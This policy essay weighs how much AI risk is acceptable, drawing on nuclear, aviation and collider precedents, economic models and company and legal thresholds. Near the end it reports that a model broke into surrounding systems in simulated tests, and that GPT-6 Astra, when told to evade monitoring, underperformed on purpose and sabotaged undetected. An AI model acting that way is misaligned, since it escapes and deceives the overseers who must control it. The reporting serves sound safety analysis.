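Neither industry's targets cover deliberate attacks. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals in 1983 because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and the outside events that aircraft designers must allow for, such as lightning and bird strikes, do not include sabotage either. Both industries deal with attackers through separate security rules. Many of the feared AI catastrophes involve someone deliberately using a model to build a weapon, or a model working around its own safeguards. To set a number for these, a developer would have to estimate how many people would try and how often they would succeed, and the nuclear and aviation targets contain no such estimate.

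## Can a limit be set on the risk of human extinction?

HSE drew up its limits for accidents such as plane crashes and reactor accidents, which can kill only so many people. Applied to an accident that would kill everyone, its limit on individual risk would allow a yearly probability at least 80 million times higher than its limit on societal risk would.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. Under HSE's limits for the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year would therefore be tolerable, and a yearly chance below 1 in a million would be broadly acceptable.

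Under the British societal limit, an accident that kills 50 or more people may occur no more than once in 5,000 years. At a slope of −1, the permitted annual frequency for N deaths is 0.01/N, because 50 divided by 5,000 is 0.01. At a slope of −2, it is 0.5/N². For human extinction, N is about 8.2 billion.

| HSE limit, applied to extinction | Permitted chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
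|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| Societal limit, slope −1 | 1 in 820 billion | 0.01 |
| Societal limit, slope −2 | 1 in 130 billion billion | under one ten-billionth |

A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 per cent per century, and it is hard to imagine a government announcing that as its policy. The societal limits are so low that no test or calculation could show that a new technology met them. They are also extrapolated across eight orders of magnitude from a decision about one cluster of plants on the Thames.

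### Why the two limits disagree

Neither individual nor societal risk limits capture how extinction differs from smaller disasters. An individual limit doesn't depend on how many other people die. A societal limit does, but at a slope of −1 it gives the last death the same weight as the first.

After an ordinary disaster, people from elsewhere treat the injured and rebuild, and regulators can correct the rules, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island. Extinction leaves nobody to do any of this. Past survival is weak evidence of safety, because anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived, even if that was unlikely. Extinction also prevents all future generations from existing.

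Some of the usual arguments for a steep slope weaken when applied to extinction. Overwhelmed hospitals, ruined towns and lost trust in an industry are harms to survivors, and extinction would leave none. The main remaining argument is the loss of the future, so the case for treating extinction as far worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths depends heavily on how much that loss matters.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

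Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced this problem in 1942. Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

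A nuclear reaction in the atmosphere can spread only if it releases energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Emil Konopinski and others compared the two rates, using assumptions that overstated the danger where they lacked data, such as on how readily nitrogen nuclei react. They calculated that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. In their 1946 report, they noted that the margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, which only bombs much larger than any then planned could produce. They also recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

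Bethe (1946) explained the conclusion to the public by comparing bombs with stars. A bomb of the time heated the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. He called the existing bombs safe "by enormous margins", but said that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test. This rule requires a new assessment whenever the technology changes, but it sets no numerical limit on the risk.

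In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Compton said that he would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that calculation "proved the figures slightly less", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. With about 2.3 billion people alive during the project, a chance of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

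There is good reason to doubt that anybody calculated such a figure, since the physicists' analysis contains no probability. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he suggested through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up. Compton never publicly corrected Buck's article. At most, the story shows how much risk one senior official thought he could justify during a war. Even that is unclear, because Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind.

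### The collider reviews

The question came up again in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Both had strong theoretical reasons to think it impossible, but they also looked for evidence that didn't depend entirely on theory.

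Cosmic rays have been causing collisions like those at RHIC on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Busza and colleagues used this to set an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe during RHIC's ten-year run. Their bound ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to set a main bound of 1 in 50 million.

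The physicists then had to say whether these bounds were low enough, and they did this badly. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues described their weakest bound, about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if the risk equalled their bound, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one, and the chance of at least one about 63 per cent.

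In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out these mistakes and asked how small the probability needed to be. After his criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring remarks and declined to say what level was acceptable. Kent says that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised paper.

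He multiplied the bound by the world population, then 6 billion. A chance of 1 in 50 million gives 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. He argued that no government would have allowed RHIC to run if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, so the bounds alone could not justify running it. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the second group, called this multiplication "absurd".

Kent assumes that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. Many economists would accept this, but ordinary people's choices don't always fit it. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, when the options were described in terms of deaths, most people preferred a gamble to a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths. De Rujula's reply is still weak, because refusing to multiply probability by harm leaves no way to compare a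 tiny chance of a vast harm with anything else.

A bound also only limits how high the risk could be, without estimating it. The true risk may have been zero, as Kent acknowledges, and he did not dispute that the theoretical arguments might be enough. He objected to claims that the bounds were sufficient without them.

### One in a thousand trillion

Kent derived a limit from British rules for radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it fell below 1 in a million a year. He took this as a judgement that society should accept at most a 1 in a million chance of killing about five people. Scaling this up to 6 billion people gives a limit for human extinction of about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year.

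He then included future generations. If 10 billion people were alive at any one time for the billion years the Earth has left, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^17 future lives, about 10 million times the present population. Including them lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22 a year.

The first step is the doubtful one, because the waste rule limits the risk to each person in the most exposed group, which Kent says may number a few or a few hundred. The permitted risk doesn't fall as the group grows, so the rule gives little support to a limit that falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. Starting from a group of 500 would also make his limit a hundred times higher. He offered the figures mainly to start a debate, and the argument for agreeing on a limit before the experiment is stronger than the argument for any particular limit.

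Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and Kent puts the risk of extinction from this at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. The test is appealing because it gives a measurable figure between HSE's individual and societal limits. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, just as the fact that everybody dies eventually wouldn't justify an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent.

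There is also the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, warns that even a one-in-a-million probability of error is far from negligible when the whole planet is at stake. It describes a review in which one team argues that the experiment is safe and another tries to find flaws in the argument. Such a review would be useful for AI too, but it could hardly establish a risk as low as 1 in a trillion, because nobody can be that sure that the teams haven't overlooked something.

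### Trading growth against extinction

These limits leave out the benefits of taking the risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts them in. In his model, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but adopting it carries a one-time chance, δ, of killing everyone immediately. Society should adopt AI if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), where U is total expected well-being over the future. The highest risk worth taking is therefore

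δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a certain level, however much consumption grows.

Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. With γ = 2, on a scale where a year at today's consumption is worth 6, no year can be worth more than 7, so even unlimited wealth could improve a year of life by only one-sixth. Future years are discounted at 2 per cent a year, 1 per cent for impatience (net of births) and 1 per cent for the chance of dying from causes other than AI. Well-being is then 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + growth).

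The result is 325 without AI, when growth is 0.02, and 341.7 with AI, when growth is 0.10. The maximum acceptable risk is therefore 1 minus 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the 0.02 that appears twice in the formula falls to 0.015. The result with AI then rises to 458, and the maximum acceptable risk to 29 per cent.

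| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because their value, unlike that of wealth, has no upper limit. From one person's point of view, dying from cancer is as bad as dying from AI, so a large enough reduction in cancer deaths can compensate for some deaths from AI.

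Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how long to run AI, and each year of running it carries the same risk of extinction. With γ = 1 and a risk of 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2 per cent a year, the best choice is never to start. Jones says he made up these yearly risks, and he does not claim to have answered whether to stop AI.

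The models also assume one planner who decides for everybody. Jones notes that poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble than the rich. Whether anyone may take such a gamble on other people's behalf is a separate question. Jones also assumes that people are indifferent between a disaster certain to kill a tenth of the population and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. He accepts that many people would find the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

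### How much to spend

A developer or government can also reduce the risk instead of just accepting or refusing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will go ahead and estimates how much of national income to spend on making it safer. If s is the share of income spent, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

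Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of a person's remaining life is measured in years of average consumption, so a life worth $10 million comes to about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the product of effectiveness, risk and the value of life is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

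That is a deliberately low estimate. The full model assumes that the risk is 1 per cent over the next decade, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. It gives no weight to future generations. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk only to 0.67 per cent. Over 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States lost about 4 per cent of GDP while limiting deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

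The model's least certain input is the effectiveness of safety research. Nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of it would remove, and it is only an assumption in the model that it would remove some.

The value of life is also less reliable here than in ordinary regulation. The US transport department's figure of $14.2 million is based on the pay workers accept for a small extra risk of death, which doesn't mean a worker would accept certain death for that sum. As the risk grows, people demand more compensation for each further increase, while the amount they can pay to avoid it is limited by their wealth. Multiplying $14.2 million by 8.2 billion people gives about $116,000 trillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's income. Nobody could pay or receive such a sum, so it is at best a rough weight for comparing risks.

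### Does extinction justify any cost?

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published in September 2026, criticizes reasoning in which the possibility of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice. It argues that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. It cites as a model the physicists of 1942, who investigated the danger until they had enough evidence to decide.

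The complaint is fair if the loss from extinction is infinite. If the loss is finite, the probability matters a great deal. For a loss of $116,000 trillion, removing a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction is worth $116 billion a year, but removing a 1 in a trillion chance is worth only $116,000 a year. Likewise, in some runs Jones finds that society should spend nothing.

The example of 1942 also supports people who warn about AI. The physicists who wanted to explode the bomb had to show that it would not ignite the air, and the burden of proof was not on Teller, who had raised the possibility. Demanding extraordinary evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe reverses that burden. The physicists could also rely on well-tested theory about how nuclei behave, and AI researchers have no comparable theory that could rule out a catastrophe.

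### Future people and tiny probabilities

Longtermists, who believe present decisions should give heavy weight to people in the distant future, argue for limits close to zero. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill stress that trillions of people may never live if the present generation makes a mistake. Jones's model partly supports this position. As the discount on the future falls to zero, so does the acceptable risk, even if AI would bring infinite wealth, because the wealth improves each life only a little and extinction prevents all future lives.

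But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that a society with a very low discount rate should accept a risk of up to about 90 per cent, since every future generation would live longer. This assumes that people who refuse AI now will never gain those longer lives in any other way. If slower medical progress or a safer AI would provide them a century later, refusing AI now would mean only a century of shorter lives, and the acceptable risk for a longtermist would again be close to zero.

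If 10^17 lives are at stake, a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. People who don't value future lives this highly can object that preventing it would then take priority over saving 50,000 people who are certain to die this year. One way to avoid this conclusion is to cap the value of the future, so that extra lives beyond some number add almost nothing. But a cap also makes the loss of a trillion future people barely worse than the loss of a much smaller number.

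The other option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores about that chance of dying within the day. This rule would be very permissive for extinction, and like a de minimis level, it would let a developer divide a large risk among many releases and ignore the risk from each.

Most of this dispute matters little for AI if researchers' estimates are even roughly right. A 5 or 10 per cent chance of extinction is not tiny, and Jones finds that a 1 per cent chance justifies heavy spending for the sake of people already alive.

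### The cost of waiting

The best argument for accepting a substantial risk is that delay also kills people. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, each year without it would mean about 30 million more deaths, or roughly 0.4 per cent of everyone alive. On that count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, as Hubinger does, would need a year of safety work to lower it to about 9.6 per cent. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent would need that year to remove more than a third of the risk.

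This calculation favors AI in two ways. It assumes that the medical benefits would arrive in full at once, although new treatments take years to test and distribute. It also counts the death of a 90-year-old the same as the death of a child, even though extinction would take far more years of life from the average victim than the diseases of old age do. Correcting either assumption, or giving any weight to future generations, means that a smaller reduction in risk would justify waiting.

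Jones leaves delay out of his calculations, though he says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and then weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. His figures of 5 or 29 per cent therefore apply to a choice between taking the risk now and giving up AI for good. If waiting would make AI safer, a society that would accept a 5 per cent risk rather than give up AI for good could still reject that risk this year.

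## Should safeguards be triggered by estimated risk or by a model's capabilities?

Even if a government settled on an acceptable chance of catastrophe, developers would still have to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. Laws and company policies use thresholds to do this. A threshold can be based on the computation used to train a model, what the model can do, or how much harm it is likely to cause.

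### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model receives extra scrutiny. It is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic calculations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10^26. A developer can calculate how much computation a model will use before training begins, and outsiders can check the amount fairly easily. More computation has generally produced more capable models, but better data or more efficient training can produce the same abilities with less.

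Most frontier developers use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. Developers measure abilities with standard tests, exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Ability is a better guide to danger than computation, but in HSE's terms it is a hazard and not yet a risk.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. It refers directly to what people care about, but nobody can measure a model's risk the way they can count operations or score a test.

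| Threshold | What it measures | When a developer can know it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training | Efficiency, actual abilities |
| Capability | Performance in tests | During and after training | Users, safeguards, society's defences |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Only as an estimate | Little in principle, but there are few data to estimate it from |

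Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and capabilities to trigger safeguards or a pause. Ideally, risk thresholds would determine when a model needs more protection, but risk estimates are still too unreliable for that, so for now risk thresholds would mainly help set the capability thresholds.

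### Deriving a capability threshold

To derive a capability threshold, a company or regulator first chooses a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. Koessler and colleagues use biological weapons as their example but give no numbers, so the figures here are invented.

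Suppose a model is allowed to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Five groups attempt such an attack each year. Each has to obtain a pathogen, grow it, prepare it so that it spreads, and release it. Without AI, a group has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the first three stages and a 20 per cent chance at the last. Each attempt therefore has a 2 in 10,000 chance of success, and the five groups together would succeed about once every 1,000 years.

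| Help from the model | Obtain | Grow | Prepare | Release | Successes per 10,000 attempts | Attacks per 1,000 years | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Some advice on growing the pathogen | 10% | 15% | 10% | 20% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert help before release | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 24 | 12 | 11 |

The limit allows one extra attack per 1,000 years. A model that gives some advice on growing the pathogen adds half of that, so it needs no safeguards for this risk. A model that gives expert help adds eleven times the limit. The capability threshold lies between the two, where a model doubles an attacker's overall chance of success. A developer could test whether a model has reached it by having novices attempt harmless versions of the laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without.

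The same calculation shows how effective the safeguards must be. To bring the expert model from 11 extra attacks down to 1, filters and identity checks would have to deny useful help to ten out of eleven attackers. A developer that knows only that its model has crossed a capability threshold cannot calculate this.

The number of attackers is the weakest input. With fifty groups a year instead of five, even the model that gives modest advice would add five attacks per 1,000 years, and the capability threshold would have to be much lower. Companies are badly placed to estimate this number because, as Koessler and colleagues observe, they know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments have the intelligence about who might attempt an attack. The period a limit covers also matters, since a limit on harm within twelve months of release would miss a weapon that takes several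 years to build.

### Informing a decision without determining it

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk but keep it anyway, because the abilities are very useful or because it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Alternatively, exceeding a risk threshold could oblige the company to run deeper tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

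This advice is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it weakens the protection against motivated reasoning that early limits are supposed to give. A company that is allowed to disregard unreliable estimates will tend to judge the inconvenient ones unreliable. Versions of the advice that involve a regulator or an outside tester guard against this better than those that let the company weigh its own estimate. Using separate assessors for each stage of an attack also helps, because someone who judges only how hard a pathogen is to grow cannot easily steer the overall estimate.

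Experts seem to share this caution. In autumn 2024, researchers at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for the white paper *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
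| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should indicate when more safeguards are needed | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

The average of zero for a strict rule is close to Koessler and colleagues' position, though Jonas Schuett worked on both papers and the survey partly used the same distinctions. On average, respondents from the private sector were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector came from the private sector, so that gap reflects few people's views. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether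 thresholds were a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that they were.

### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors.

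Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies with capability thresholds, and all three kept this approach in their 2025 versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong, published reports that year on testing, safeguards and thresholds. Schuett and colleagues cite it among their sources for defining a capability threshold by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards. The leading companies have therefore kept their promise to set thresholds, using the kind they already had. The promise did not require them to state what likelihood of harm they consider intolerable, and they have not done so.

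### The developers' frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. If a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

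In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The document sorts risks into tiers and includes a step called "systemic risk acceptance determination", but OpenAI (2026) describes its older framework as the foundation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the older framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out separate protections for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release.

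Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that all three companies, in the risk modelling behind their thresholds, mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Only Anthropic said it planned to consider likelihood.

Anthropic now estimates risk in words. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, the company publishes risk reports and a list of dated safety goals. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal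 system tampering* reports that the company also raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cyber incidents that involved its models.

This is closer to a risk threshold than anything OpenAI applies, and a rating that can go up is informative. But "low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, so readers can't compare it with HSE's limits or another company's "low".

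The safety goals are more specific. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's filters on biological and chemical weapons, and for that method to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, about three months early. Such a goal commits the company to an improvement but does not require it to stop if the improvement fails.

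Anthropic also has a threshold that concerns its own progress as much as any single model. The company would meet it if AI-assisted research doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

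Judging by the models a company expects to build gives it time to prepare, which testing a finished model does not. But the response to this threshold still seems unsettled. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in an earlier filing that it did not expect that it could safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its policy.

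### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a capability threshold works in practice. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting to confirm the model's level. OpenAI had taken similar precautions in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology.

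OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra had chained previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the computer running it. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Neither these results nor the two conditions involve an estimate of how likely anyone is to use the model for an attack.

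The threshold triggered stronger protection during development as well as before release. It probably also contributed to the delays, but how much is unclear. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which had not involved Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments as reasons for urgency.

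The threshold did not determine whether OpenAI would release Astra. OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and decided that they did. It released the model on 3 September but initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the restrictions also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

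Some of the published evidence on the safeguards was encouraging. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests with the usual safeguards switched off, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, whereas Sol did so 56 per cent of the time.

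Whether 91.5 per cent is enough depends on facts outside the test. If an attacker made twenty independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 83 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because OpenAI has other filters behind the model and watches for suspicious accounts, but it could be higher for a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal. A risk estimate would have to include all of this, along with the number of attackers and what a successful one could do.

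But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI weighed this against the model's better behaviour elsewhere, but its framework doesn't specify how much better a model must behave to make up for being harder to monitor.

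Two months later OpenAI put GPT-6 Cyber in the same Critical category. It built this model to find and exploit security flaws, and released it only to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, has begun to fix them. The two models have the same rating but carry quite different risks, because the earlier one was offered to the public with its most dangerous abilities restricted, while GPT-6 Cyber is a hacking tool for selected professionals.

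### Where capability thresholds fall short

Capability thresholds are unlikely to be equally strict in every area, even when they share a label such as "Critical". A company might set its cyber threshold where a model would cause a few extra attacks a decade, and its biological threshold where a model would cause one extra pandemic a century, without having chosen either figure.

A risk threshold can apply one unit, such as expected deaths, to every kind of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rules for rocket launches, which used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer that had reached such a combined limit could allow more risk in one area only by allowing less in another.

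Companies can also move their thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because the framework's previous version had set a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their beliefs. A year later, harmful manipulation returned as a risk category in the document OpenAI wrote to satisfy new laws. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons during the period covered by its August report.

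The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the third version of Anthropic's policy for dropping the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticisms with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to the Mythos model and strict filters on biology.

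Some of these changes may be improvements. OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document", and a company that learns that a capability is less dangerous than it feared ought to raise the threshold. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company raised a threshold for that reason or because it was willing to accept more risk. If the company had also published a risk threshold, it could change the capability threshold and show the new estimate that justified the change, while keeping the risk threshold the same. To accept more risk, it would have to change the risk threshold.

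The most serious weakness of capability thresholds is that they specify when a company needs safeguards but not how good those safeguards have to be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient. A critique from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework wasn't much of a commitment. The experts in the OECD and Oxford survey agreed that it is still unclear what safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13).

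Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how users prompt it and what tools they connect to it. A test result therefore describes a model in one setting. An attacker with better tools may get the model to do more than the test showed, while a company that restricts access may make it much safer than the result suggests.

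Risk thresholds would not remove these problems, because a company can hide optimistic assumptions in a risk estimate more easily than it can fake a benchmark score. In the invented example, the company could assume 5 attackers or 50, and few outsiders could prove either figure wrong. It therefore makes sense to keep capability thresholds, which testers can check, as the trigger for safeguards, and to use a published risk model to decide how strong those safeguards must be.

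Developers could start on this without committing to a limit. OpenAI already publishes how often Astra refuses forbidden requests. If it also published how many such requests it receives, how many get past every filter, and how quickly it closes the accounts responsible, outsiders could begin to fill in the risk model themselves.

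## How do AI laws define too much risk?

Company policies specify when a model needs safeguards but not how much risk may remain once they are in place, and legislators have not set that limit either. The American laws on frontier AI define how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how likely such a harm can be before the risk is too high. European law requires developers to keep the remaining risk acceptable but lets each developer propose its own definition of "acceptable".

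### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's legislature came closest to setting a rule for when developers must stop. Its bill SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He convened a group of experts, and a year later he signed SB 53, which draws on their report. An analysis for the California Legislature calls the new law much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", because it relies on transparency.

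New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to largely follow California's law. Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

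| Bill | Killed or seriously injured | Damage | Causes that count | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
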